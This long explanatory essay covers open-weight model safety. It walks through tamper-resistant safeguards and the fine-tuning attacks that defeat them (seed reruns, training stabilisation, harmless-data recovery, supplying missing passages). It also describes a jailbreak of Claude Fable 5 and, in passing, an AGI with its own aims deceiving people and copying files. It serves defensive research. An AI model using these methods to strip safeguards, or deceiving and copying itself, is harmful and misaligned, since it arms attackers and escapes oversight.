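chance of success = chance that the model complies × chance that it succeeds if it complies

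Suppose that editing a model raises the chance that it complies with an attacker's request from 10% to 90%. If the model can complete 1% of attacks, the attacker's chance of success rises from 0.1% to 0.9%. If it can complete 50%, the chance rises from 5% to 45%. The same edit may cost the same in both cases, but the attacker gains fifty times as much in the second. The calculation is simplified, since a real attacker can rephrase a request and try again, but it shows why a harmless demonstration on an old model is weak evidence about a new one. On the same 100 tasks, GLM-5.2 took control of no programs and GLM-5.3 took control of four.

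The fact that information is already public is also less reassuring once a model can act on it at low cost. In one of Anthropic's sessions, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 turned an already known Chrome flaw into a working attack, which normally takes a specialist's time. The model ran for eight hours with 20 minutes of human attention, and would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The person supervising was a security researcher, so the session does not show that a beginner could have done the same.

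The argument that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm would mostly not apply to an AGI, which could by definition do most of what its refusals were meant to prevent. An attacker might still lack laboratory equipment, materials or enough computing power, and might face defenders with equally capable systems. Those obstacles lie outside the weights, so editing the model would not remove them.

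## Safeguards designed to survive tampering

Removing a model's ordinary refusals costs a few thousand dollars or less, so researchers have looked for safeguards that last when someone else holds the weights. Some researchers simulate attacks on a finished model and train it to withstand them, or make it stop working if someone alters it. Others start earlier, either keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model or confining that knowledge to a part the developer can delete before release.

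Many of these experiments measure dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. The questions ask about expert knowledge close to hazardous information, but leave out the hazardous information. Random guessing scores about 25%. A defence has worked if, after an attack, the model still scores near 25% on WMDP and does well on ordinary subjects.

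### Training against simulated attacks

The best-known method is TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied to a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. They first gave the model a simple safeguard that scrambles its internal activity on dangerous topics. Then, 750 times, they fine-tuned a copy of the model for 64 steps, as an attacker would, measured how much dangerous knowledge came back, and changed the original model so that the same attack would recover less. (A step is one adjustment of the weights, made after the model processes a small batch of text.)

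A model full of random numbers would resist every attack, so the training must also preserve ordinary abilities. TAR looks for the weights *θ* that minimise this quantity:

λ₁ × (average over simulated attacks of L_safe(attack(*θ*))) + λ₂ × L_ordinary(*θ*)

Here attack(*θ*) stands for the weights after a simulated attack. L_safe is high if the attacked model has regained the dangerous knowledge. L_ordinary is high if the unattacked model has become worse at ordinary text, or if its internal activity on that text has changed. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the two aims. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues gave the first aim three or four times the weight of the second. Calculating exactly how each weight affects the result of a 64-step attack would take a great deal of computation, so they treated the attack as a fixed change added to the weights.

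For L_safe, Tamirisa and colleagues trained the attacked model to be as uncertain as possible about dangerous text, spreading its predictions over many possible next words. This defense eventually held through all 64 steps of the attack. The more obvious choice, making the model as wrong as possible about that text, disrupted only the first few steps, after which the attack recovered.

They then tried up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of 500 steps, on each protected model. The percentages below are correct answers:

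| Subject | Dangerous knowledge, no defence | Dangerous knowledge, TAR after attacks | Ordinary knowledge, no defence | Ordinary knowledge, TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Hacking | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

On average, the protected models lost 10.6 percentage points on ordinary subjects, a large loss for a developer whose rivals publish unprotected models. The averages in the third column also overstate the strength of the defence, because an attacker needs only one method that works. In biology, 20 of the 26 attacks left the model below 45%, but six brought it above 50%, and the best reached 68%, almost the score of the undefended model. TAR was weakest against kinds of fine-tuning that were not included in its training.

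TAR did less to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, a TAR model gave harmful answers to 63.9% of test requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model.

### From thousands of steps to hundreds

In the first version of the paper, from August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues reported resistance to 28 attacks of up to 5,000 steps and called tamper resistance "a tractable problem". In the version published in 2025, they claimed resistance to only hundreds of steps and did not explain the change where they stated the new limit.

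In October 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues announced on their project page that they had found contamination in the data they used to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. They trained a new model and asked people to test it instead.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), a group from Princeton and Google, used the original program to run three of the original attacks five times each, changing the random seed (a number that sets the chance elements of training) each time. Some runs failed, as Tamirisa and colleagues had reported. But after the best run of each attack, the model scored more than 60% on the biology questions, close to its score before TAR, so an attacker could defeat the defence by repeating an attack with different seeds.

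These attacks lasted 1,000 steps, so they refute the claim about thousands of steps but not, strictly, the later one about hundreds. In the published version, Tamirisa and colleagues thank five of the re-testers for discussions, and they probably narrowed the claim partly because of what those researchers had found. They also seem to have strengthened their own attacks, since a competing defence scored 57.7% after the attacks in the first version and 64.9% in the second.

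Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned the TAR model on ordinary biology, the material it was supposed to retain, and its score on the dangerous questions largely recovered. That text could not have taught the model the missing knowledge, so TAR must have suppressed the knowledge without removing it from the weights.

The re-test also suggests why TAR had seemed to work. The first few steps of fine-tuning a protected model were unstable, so the weights changed wildly and the model broke. Attackers could largely prevent this with standard techniques for stabilizing training. Evaluators can easily miss this weakness, because an attack that fails due to poor settings looks the same as one that fails because the knowledge is gone.

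Another defence, RepNoise, was no more robust. Its developers had reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Qi and colleagues removed much of this protection by fine-tuning the model on 100 harmless examples.

### Models that break when someone alters them

The instability in TAR was a side effect, but other researchers have tried to cause such breakdowns deliberately. In 2023, Peter Henderson and colleagues trained small language models, which they called "self-destructing models", so that an attacker would have trouble teaching them a harmful task. Later versions lose their general abilities under harmful fine-tuning, which leaves the attacker with a model that no longer refuses but is no longer useful either.

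Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, recorded such a collapse when they fine-tuned a TAR model for 500 steps. Averaged over the attack, the model got about 8% of the dangerous biology questions right and about 14% of the general ones. Both figures are well below the 25% expected from guessing on four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

If tampering makes a model break down, the attacker can easily recover because the original file is intact. A safe that destroys its contents when a burglar drills into it works because there are no copies. A model's weights can be copied for almost nothing, so the attacker loses only one attempt and can try again with different settings. The defence would work only if nearly every attempt failed, and TAR did not meet that standard.

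The breakdown also has to start before the attacker succeeds. An attacker who suppresses refusal directly, as Kuo and colleagues did with a model of this kind, may never trigger the breakdown.

A model designed to break when fine-tuned may harm honest users more than attackers. A hospital adapting a model to its own records would also fine-tune it, and would lose time and money if this ruined the model. The model therefore has to distinguish harmful fine-tuning from harmless, but an attacker can mix the two. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem with the retrained TAR model, which had become oversensitive to harmless questions about biology.

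### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

TAR and self-destructing models both start with a model that has already learned the dangerous material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed that material before training. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some of the models they filtered out documents related to biological threats.

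The filter flagged any document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms. The strict version deleted every flagged document, between 8% and 10% of the total. A milder version used a small AI model to check the flagged documents in the last stage of training and restored about half of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, though many of the deleted documents were harmless.

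O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on scientific papers about the missing subjects. The longest attacks ran for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens and took 17 hours on two high-end chips. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences developers add to a finished model last only several hundred steps in tests by outsiders.

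The filtered models also passed the test that TAR had failed. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, the models' knowledge of biological threats did not improve. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous topics. This is good evidence that filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous facts, since harmless text can restore suppressed knowledge but cannot supply facts the model never learned.

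One attack, which directly altered the filtered models' internal activity, worked surprisingly well, but only when the prompt showed all the answer options together. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it helped the models exploit clues in the options. Such clues are a serious problem in this field, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. A moderate score on the full set, such as TAR's 35%, could reflect guesswork as much as knowledge, though a score above 60% is harder to explain that way.

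The main gap in the defence is that a user can supply the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. A model connected to a search engine could find such passages itself.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it much worse at using the supplied passage, but fine-tuning removed this protection. None of the models resisted an attacker who both fine-tuned them and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right passage could read it without the model. This is a good argument for a model that only repeats what it reads, but a weaker one for an agent that can combine hundreds of papers into a plan and carry out parts of it.

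The researchers also tried to go beyond keeping the model ignorant by teaching it false facts about biological threats. This did not improve on filtering and often raised the model's scores on the dangerous questions. The false documents may have made the model familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

Filtering has done much less against tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise facts appear in only a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a tendency from almost any text and needs no specialised knowledge to show it. Their explanation is plausible but untested.

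### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Filtering also takes the knowledge away from people with good reasons to use it, such as a vaccine laboratory that may need a model that understands dangerous viruses. A developer could train one model with virology and another without, but each additional frontier model would be extremely expensive.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, propose a way to get both from one training run. The work is a collaboration between Anthropic and AE Studio, a software and research company. Their method, GRAM (Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules), adds a module, which is a small group of artificial neurons, to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject.

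When the model trains on virology, it uses both its general weights and a virology module to predict the text. But training mainly adjusts the module and sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged, so most of what the model learns about virology ends up in the module. On ordinary text, the researchers occasionally switch on a random module so that the model works well with or without it. The developer deletes the virology module to produce a version that lacks virology knowledge.

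Roland and colleagues first tested the method on children's stories, with modules for topics such as aliens. They then trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text and four sensitive subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. For each subject, they used about 0.25% as much text as they did general text. Deleting a module removed the model's ability in that subject nearly as well as never training on it. Fine-tuning on the deleted subject restored little more ability than it did in a model whose training data had been filtered to exclude it, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge in a finished model failed almost completely.

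Each of four modules can be present or absent, so one training run can yield 16 versions of the model. Filtering would need a separate run for each version.

GRAM did better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half of the training data. Filtering removes only text labelled as dangerous, so the filtered model still trained on the unlabelled virology. Under GRAM, all the modules were active for unlabelled text, but the virology module, which already handled the subject, learned much more from the unlabelled virology than the others did. Deleting that module therefore removed some of the knowledge learned from unlabelled text. Real training data also has many missing labels, but its labelling errors are less random than those in the experiment.

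GRAM offers roughly the same protection as filtering the training data against someone who downloads the published model, but less against someone who steals the developer's files. The developer has one complete file containing every module, at least until it deletes the modules, and anyone who steals that file gets all the dangerous knowledge. A developer that trains only on filtered data has no such file.

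The largest model in these experiments had 5 billion parameters, and the researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a GRAM model into an assistant that follows instructions. AE Studio (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, cited the research in July as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. But Anthropic has not used GRAM in its products and says it is not sure it ever will.

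### Comparing the defences

Developers of these defences have mostly tested their own work, each with different attacks and measures. Two projects in 2026 tried to evaluate the defences consistently.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 21 open-weight models keep refusing harmful requests after nine kinds of tampering. For each pairing of model and tampering method, it tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's score on a general test by no more than 10%. This limit matters because a badly damaged model may agree to everything but be useless.

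An automatic grader rated the answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, including five versions of Llama 3 with built-in defences, one of them TAR. Hossain and colleagues conclude that current defences of this kind "largely fail" when an attacker can search for good settings. The result agrees with what Qi and colleagues found by repeating attacks, and it covers many more models.

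TamperTest measures dangerous knowledge, and follows a model throughout an attack instead of only at the end. A defence that lasts 400 steps is better than one that fails after 50, even if both eventually fail. Dahlgren and Muhamed score each model by the average, over the attack, of:

safety × capability

A model's score is its safety (the share of dangerous biology questions it gets wrong) multiplied by its capability (the share of general questions it gets right). Suppose a model answers 65% of the general questions correctly. If it can only guess at the dangerous ones and gets 25% right, it scores 0.75 × 0.65, or about 0.49. If it answers 70% of the dangerous ones correctly, it scores 0.30 × 0.65, or about 0.20.

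None of the 11 models came close to 0.49. The best of the three specially defended models scored 0.321. It was defended with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's internal activity while training it to behave safely. But an undefended Llama 3.1 scored 0.316, and with only 100 questions per test, a difference of 0.005 is not meaningful. A model defended with a method related to circuit breaking scored 0.297. TAR came last because of its collapse. Its score is 0.145 in the paper's table and 0.161 in the text.

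Microsoft's small Phi-3 model, which had no special defence, scored highest, at 0.358. Dahlgren and Muhamed suggest that its carefully selected training data may have left out some of the dangerous material. If so, the result would support filtering, but they did not test the idea.

Filtering has held best, and modular training has come close to it in its developers' own experiments, but neither benchmark compares the two with the other defences. The 10,000-step result comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who built the filtered models and acknowledge that better attacks might extract more. TAR's first results also came from its developers, but the filtering result deserves more confidence than those did because the filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out knowledge after fine-tuning on harmless text.

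### The attacker's cost

The number of training steps a defence withstands is a poor measure of how hard it is to defeat. Once attackers have the chips, program and data for 100 steps, they can run several thousand at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues note that even an attack of thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

Makers of safes have a more useful standard. Qi and colleagues cite a rating that certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. The owner can use this rating to judge whether a burglar would find the safe worth opening, though it does not guarantee that nobody will ever open it.

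For a model, the natural comparison is with what attackers would spend if they did not have it:

attacker's saving = cost of getting the ability elsewhere − cost of restoring it in the released model

If training an equally capable model from scratch would cost $50 million and removing the safeguard costs $200, the release saves the attacker nearly all of the $50 million. If removal costs $45 million, the release saves only $5 million. Tamirisa and colleagues use the same reasoning to limit the attacks they consider. They assume attackers will not spend a large fraction of the original training cost, because attackers with that much to spend could train their own model without safeguards.

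By this standard, even the best result so far is modest. The attack on the filtered models used 305 million tokens, while their original training used 550 billion. Each token takes roughly the same computation, so the attack needed about 0.055% of the computation used in training. The experiment shows that the defence survives an attack of that size, but not that it would survive one a hundred times larger, which would still take less than 6% of the training computation.

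Undoing a filter would also probably take much less computation than training a new model. A filtered model can already read, reason and understand ordinary biology, so an attacker has to teach it only the missing subject. If the documents that the strict filter deleted were of average length, they contained about 47 billion tokens. Training on all of them would take less than a tenth of the computation used in the original training, and an attacker who wanted one skill would need only some of them.

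Attackers also need good data, which O'Brien and colleagues think may be harder to obtain than computing power. They cite a cost of more than $200,000 for producing WMDP's questions and training texts, which are fairly harmless. A dataset on real weapons would require rare experts willing to help. But nobody has measured how much data an attacker needs, and capable AI systems may make it cheaper to collect.

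An attacker's alternatives to defeating the safeguard also change. If another developer has published an equally capable model without the safeguard, attackers can download that one, and even a perfect defence in the first model protects nobody. Training also gets cheaper each year, perhaps by a factor of six. Even if defeating a safeguard cost as much as training a new model does today, the safeguard would protect less after two years, because training a new model would be far cheaper by then.

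### Whether these defences would work for an AGI

An AI that knew no virology could still be an AGI, since it could match human experts at most other intellectual tasks. But human experts can also learn new subjects. A chemist can become a virologist by reading papers, asking questions and running experiments. An AGI that learned as well as a chemist could do much of the same, and would probably read much faster.

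The gap that O'Brien and colleagues found would then be much wider. They had to give their model the passage containing the answer. An AGI could work out what it did not know, search for it, and fill in steps that no single document explains. Filtering a fact out of the training data doesn't keep it from a system that can derive it from what remains. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge this way from harmless training data. They also leave open whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need stricter filtering.

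The experiments with GRAM give a small indication of the problem. Deleting the virology module reduced performance more in larger models, compared with complete models of the same size. But even without the module, the larger models were better at virology than the smaller ones. General ability made up for some of the missing knowledge even at 5 billion parameters.

A reader of Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post asked whether the method would remain useful once models could learn continually and work out missing knowledge for themselves. The reply was that it would, partly because a developer could see a user feeding the model large amounts of virology and step in, though this works only for a hosted model. The other reason, which also applies to published weights, was that a model that has to read millions of tokens of virology before it can help costs more to use than one that already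 knows the subject.

A model's ignorance may also be harder to overcome than it seems. Human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field because they know what to look for and can recognise a bad source. The same may be true of AI systems. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether a large, ignorant model with a search tool can match a knowledgeable one on complex tasks. An AGI might need years to learn what it lacks, as people do, or only a few hours.

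Hacking knowledge is harder to leave out of a model than virology. A programmer who understands how software fails can use that knowledge to repair a program or break into it, and the two tasks share most of their steps. A filter that removed everything useful to an attacker would also remove much of what makes a model good at programming, and programming is one of the main reasons people pay for models. Casper and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem.

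TAR's results on hacking come from multiple-choice questions about security. Answering those is very different from breaking into a network, so the results don't settle whether the safeguard would prevent real attacks. GRAM's cybersecurity module has a similar limitation, because Roland and colleagues judged it by how well the model predicted text. A model can also learn to hack through practice, as GLM-5.3 largely did, and anyone with the weights of a filtered model and enough computing power could train it the same way.

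These methods do even less about an AGI that pursues aims of its own. Aims are tendencies rather than facts, and filtering has not worked well on tendencies. A system without knowledge of virology would have fewer ways to cause harm, but it could still deceive people, earn money and copy files.

The best argument for these defences is that they can stop most misusers, even if they don't stop all of them. Few people who might misuse a model have the expertise to run a long fine-tuning attack, and fewer still could assemble the data for it. Someone who downloads a filtered model and asks it how to make a pathogen more dangerous will get a poor answer, however cleverly they phrase the question. Raising the cost of restoring that knowledge from $200 to $200,000 would discourage nearly everyone who removes safeguards for amusement.

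An attacker who restores the knowledge can share the result with everyone. If the work costs $200,000 and a thousand people download it, the cost comes to $200 each. The defence therefore works best if those who can afford to defeat it don't want to share their work. That may be true of intelligence agencies and most companies, but it is less likely to be true of a criminal group that could sell copies or a wealthy enthusiast who believes that all models should be unrestricted.

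## What can still be controlled once weights are out

Once someone has removed a model's safeguards and shared the result, any remaining control has to come from outside the weights. The developer of a hosted model can switch it off, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

### Switching off a hosted model

On 9 June Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and was limited to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access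 to Fable 5* (2026).

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the order on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day.

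*Fable’s Return and Fallout* describes the suspension of general access to Fable 5 as the first to result from a government's intervention. Anthropic withdrew the model, which by its own count hundreds of millions of people used, then repaired it and restored access. Because Anthropic hosted the model, no customer could keep using the old version. The company had also begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, so it could look for past uses of a jailbreak discovered later.

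American users lost access because of an order aimed at foreigners, and the new classifier blocks more harmless programming requests than before. Anthropic thought the order was unjustified. It reported that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot, which usually publishes its weights. This account comes from the company the order targeted. If it is right, the episode is good evidence that a hosted model can be withdrawn quickly, but it also shows that a government may withdraw one without reducing what attackers can do.

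If researchers had instead found the problem in GLM-5.3 after Z.ai published its weights, Z.ai could have closed its own service but not shut down copies on other people's servers. Those copies run without contacting Z.ai and can run without an internet connection. A repaired version would have reached only the users who chose to install it, and Z.ai would have had no record of what people had done with their copies. A developer could write code that requires permission before the model starts, but anyone who has the weights can run them with different code.

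### Websites, licences and liability

The easiest place to interrupt the spread of a published model is the website that distributes it. A site such as Hugging Face can delete a file and close the uploader's account, and a court can order it to. But people can download many copies before the site acts. The Italian IT company noze counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 by 2 September, eight days after the date it gives for the release. That averages about 12,000 a day, so even a site that reacted within a day could have been too late to prevent thousands of downloads. GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version, had been downloaded 441,348 times. One person or automated system may account for many downloads, but anyone who keeps a copy can upload it again.

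Versions made by other people make removal even harder. Within days, volunteers had published compressed copies in several formats, and the model's page on Hugging Face later listed 37 compressed versions. A site that wanted to remove the model would have to find every version. Even then, copies could remain on sites in other countries or on file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, where the leaked LLaMA weights spread in 2023.

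Licences deter misuse by people who have something to lose from a lawsuit. A large company will probably comply, but enforcement elsewhere is weak. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited this. GLM-5.3's licence requires a security review for the largest hosting companies. GLM-5.3-Flash, which people downloaded more than four times as often, has the standard MIT licence, which has no such requirement.

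Liability could affect more people than a licence, because a court can award damages against a developer, a hosting company or a user who never agreed to one. In September 2026 an article on Lawfare, a US site about law and national security, mentioned holding companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues more generally that firms that provide access to models are often best placed to act. That is plausible when a company rents out a model and can see its customers, but someone who runs a model at home has no provider.

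The threat of liability mainly influences developers before release, when a developer who expects to pay for damage has a reason to test the model or keep it private. Afterwards, a victim would have to show which model an attacker used, and the developer could argue that the person who removed the safeguards caused the harm. A developer also can't pay more in damages than it has. If a company worth $10 billion released a model that caused $1 trillion of damage, it could pay for at most 1% of the damage. For harm on the scale that worries Aguirre, liability would therefore deter a small developer much less than the size of the damage suggests.

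### The hardware a copy needs

To run a model, a computer must hold its weights in memory:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter

GLM-5.3 has about 753 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the most precise format Z.ai published, the model takes up 1,506 gigabytes. A server with eight 141-gigabyte chips has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs two of them. At one byte per parameter, it takes up 753 gigabytes and fits on one server, with 375 gigabytes left for the text it is working on. At half a byte, it takes up about 377 gigabytes and could fit on three chips, with some loss of quality.

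This is an obstacle for an individual. A top consumer graphics card has 32 gigabytes of memory, so even the half-byte version would need twelve of them. A few desktop computers have enough ordinary memory to hold that version, but they run it slowly. GLM-5.3-Flash is easier to run, since its 321 billion parameters take up about 161 gigabytes at half a byte each. An individual can also pay to use an open-weight model that a company hosts, though the company can add its own filters and close the account.

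A criminal group that wants to run a stripped model can rent the server instead of building one. At an illustrative price of $3 an hour per chip, eight chips would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 for a month of continuous use. Many legitimate small businesses spend more than that on computing. The group would have to deceive the cloud company about its purpose or pay with somebody else's account.

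A state can buy many servers and run them where no foreign company can disconnect them. An intelligence agency with 1,000 servers could run 1,000 copies of GLM-5.3, each handling several tasks, while the criminal group had one. Hardware therefore limits how many copies an attacker can run much more than whether it can run one at all.

An AGI might need more memory. A model with 10 trillion parameters would take up 10,000 gigabytes at one byte per parameter. It would need nine of these servers, which together would rent for $216 an hour at the same assumed price. An individual could not afford that for long, but a well-funded criminal group could. Future methods might also fit the same abilities into a much smaller model, as past methods have.

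The supply of computing power is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips. At that rate it doubles about every five and a half months, although Epoch AI expects growth to slow. More capacity usually means lower prices and more companies renting out servers, so hardware scarcity will probably limit the use of any given model less over time. The largest new models need more hardware, which partly offsets this.

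### Cloud companies and export controls

Cloud companies control much of the hardware that can run released weights. They know who pays for a server, can refuse a customer, and can shut the machine down. It is much harder for them to know what a customer is running. An agent repairing software and one attacking it may use the same model and similar amounts of power. Some chips can also keep data encrypted while they process it. This protects a developer's weights from theft by a cloud company, but it would also prevent the company from seeing that a customer was running a stolen model.

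In January 2024 the US government proposed that cloud companies check the identities of foreign customers and report certain large training runs. The rules never took effect. Identity checks would help investigators after an attack. They would also make it harder for a known criminal or a sanctioned company to rent a server, but a customer with a clean record who lied about what the server was for would usually pass.

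Governments can also restrict models through export controls, but these have a gap for open weights. In January 2025 the US created an export category for the weights of models whose training used at least 10^26 operations. The category excluded any model that had been "published", according to WilmerHale's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls on AI* (2025). It would therefore have restricted closed models, whose developers already guarded them, but not open models that anyone could download. The government announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and removed the category in November 2026.

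The June order against Anthropic, by contrast, was a letter telling one company that it needed a licence. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known US use of export controls against a particular frontier model. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review notes that it is unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreigner's question. Whatever the courts decide, such a letter works because the company can comply. If Z.ai received one about copies of GLM-5.3 already in Europe, nobody could carry it out.

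Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, where many people depend on a few suppliers. Published weights don't offer such a chokepoint because too many people can pass them on. Advanced chips are more promising because only a few companies design and manufacture them.

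A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened control over chips in foreign data centres. According to BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, the rule is meant to stop companies getting around limits on chip shipments by using the chips remotely from another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centres already providing such computing power have 90 days to get a licence.

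The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's total by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it handles. The H200, a widely used Nvidia chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H200s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. One such server running GLM-5.3 has about 1% of the threshold amount.

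The rule could make it harder for a Chinese company to train a new open-weight model or serve one to millions of customers. It does almost nothing to stop a small group from running a copy of a model already released, and it does not apply to groups based in Britain or the United States. Just Security similarly argues that export controls on open models themselves would do little about misuse at home. It adds that developers would have to check every user's identity, which would destroy the open access that makes these models useful.

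Chinese chips limit what the US can achieve this way. The documentation Z.ai published with GLM-5.3 included instructions for running the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's customers in China don't need a US licence to keep using the chips they already have.

### Chips that check their own use

Some researchers and legislators want to build controls into the chips themselves. The simplest proposal is for a chip to prove where it is. A trusted server sends it a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time this takes sets a limit on the distance:

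maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches Singapore within 10 milliseconds of a request being sent from there, the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and in practice closer, because signals in cables are slower. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometres away, could not reply in under 30 milliseconds. Its owner could delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but could make it seem nearer only by extracting the key or defeating the check in some other way.

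The Chip Security Act, a bill in the US Congress, would use tracking to detect chips diverted to China. It was still before Congress in late April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Nvidia said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software to check where its chips are. Location checks are therefore close to practical use, but they reveal only that a chip is in the wrong country, so they would not detect someone in a permitted country running a model whose safeguards have been removed.

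More ambitious designs would limit what a chip does. A chip might need a digital permit every few weeks, so that its maker could disable it by not renewing the permit. It might produce a signed record of the software it ran, which an inspector could check. A sealed processor beside it might block work that broke a set of rules. Today's chips already contain some of the parts, such as secure keys and signed reports on their software. Researchers are still working on complete systems that could enforce limits on AI work even if a chip's owner tried to defeat them.

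Deciding what such a chip should refuse to run is also difficult. It could compare a model's weights with a list of banned models, using a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the whole file. But changing one of GLM-5.3's 753 billion numbers would change the fingerprint. A list of approved models would be much harder to evade, because the chip would refuse to run anything not on it, including a stripped copy. Somebody would then have to approve every version anyone wanted to use. Özcan and colleagues counted more than 200,000 text-generating models on Hugging Face in 2025, most of which were presumably harmless.

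Whoever could approve models or disable chips would have great power over everyone who relied on them. Many countries would hesitate to buy chips that a foreign government could turn off, and might buy Chinese ones instead. Anyone who stole the keys for issuing permits could disable chips around the world or keep forbidden ones running.

None of this would work on most chips already sold. Engineers can't add a sealed processor to a chip through a software update, and owners can refuse updates that restrict their older chips. But if every new chip had the controls and total computing capacity kept growing 4.6-fold a year, the older chips' share of capacity would fall to about 22% after one year and under 5% after two. Slower growth would make those shares larger.

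But the older chips would still exist and could run as many copies of a given model as before. Eight of them would be enough for an attacker who needed eight, even if older chips had become a small share of the world's total. Controls on new chips could eventually limit large-scale training and the number of AGI copies that run at once, but they would not prevent a determined group from running a few.

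### Staged release

A developer has far more control over a model before publishing its weights than after. In a staged release, the developer first tests the model internally, then gives it to selected partners, then sells access to it, and publishes the weights last, if at all. The developer can stop at any stage if, for example, outside experts find a dangerous ability or customers misuse the model in unexpected ways. It can withdraw a hosted model and still publish the weights later, but it can't recall weights it has already published.

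This gives caution a value of its own, which a simple calculation can express. Suppose a delay costs society *D* in lost benefits, and there is a probability *p* that it reveals a problem serious enough to stop the release, avoiding harm *H*. The delay is worth it if:

*p* × *H* > *D*

A delay with a 1% chance of preventing $10 billion of damage is worth up to $100 million. The developer has less reason to wait, because it bears much of the cost in lost customers, while other people would suffer most of the harm. Waiting also loses its benefit if a rival publishes an equally capable model first, which is likely because open models lag only a short time behind closed ones.

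Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access based on demonstrated safety. Developers would share a model more widely only with credible evidence that they could manage the risks, and would restrict it if there were a credible threat of misuse. The researchers note that no standard for this is widely adopted, so one company may freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous. A standard would also have to cover what the model could do after attackers modify it, which OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss.

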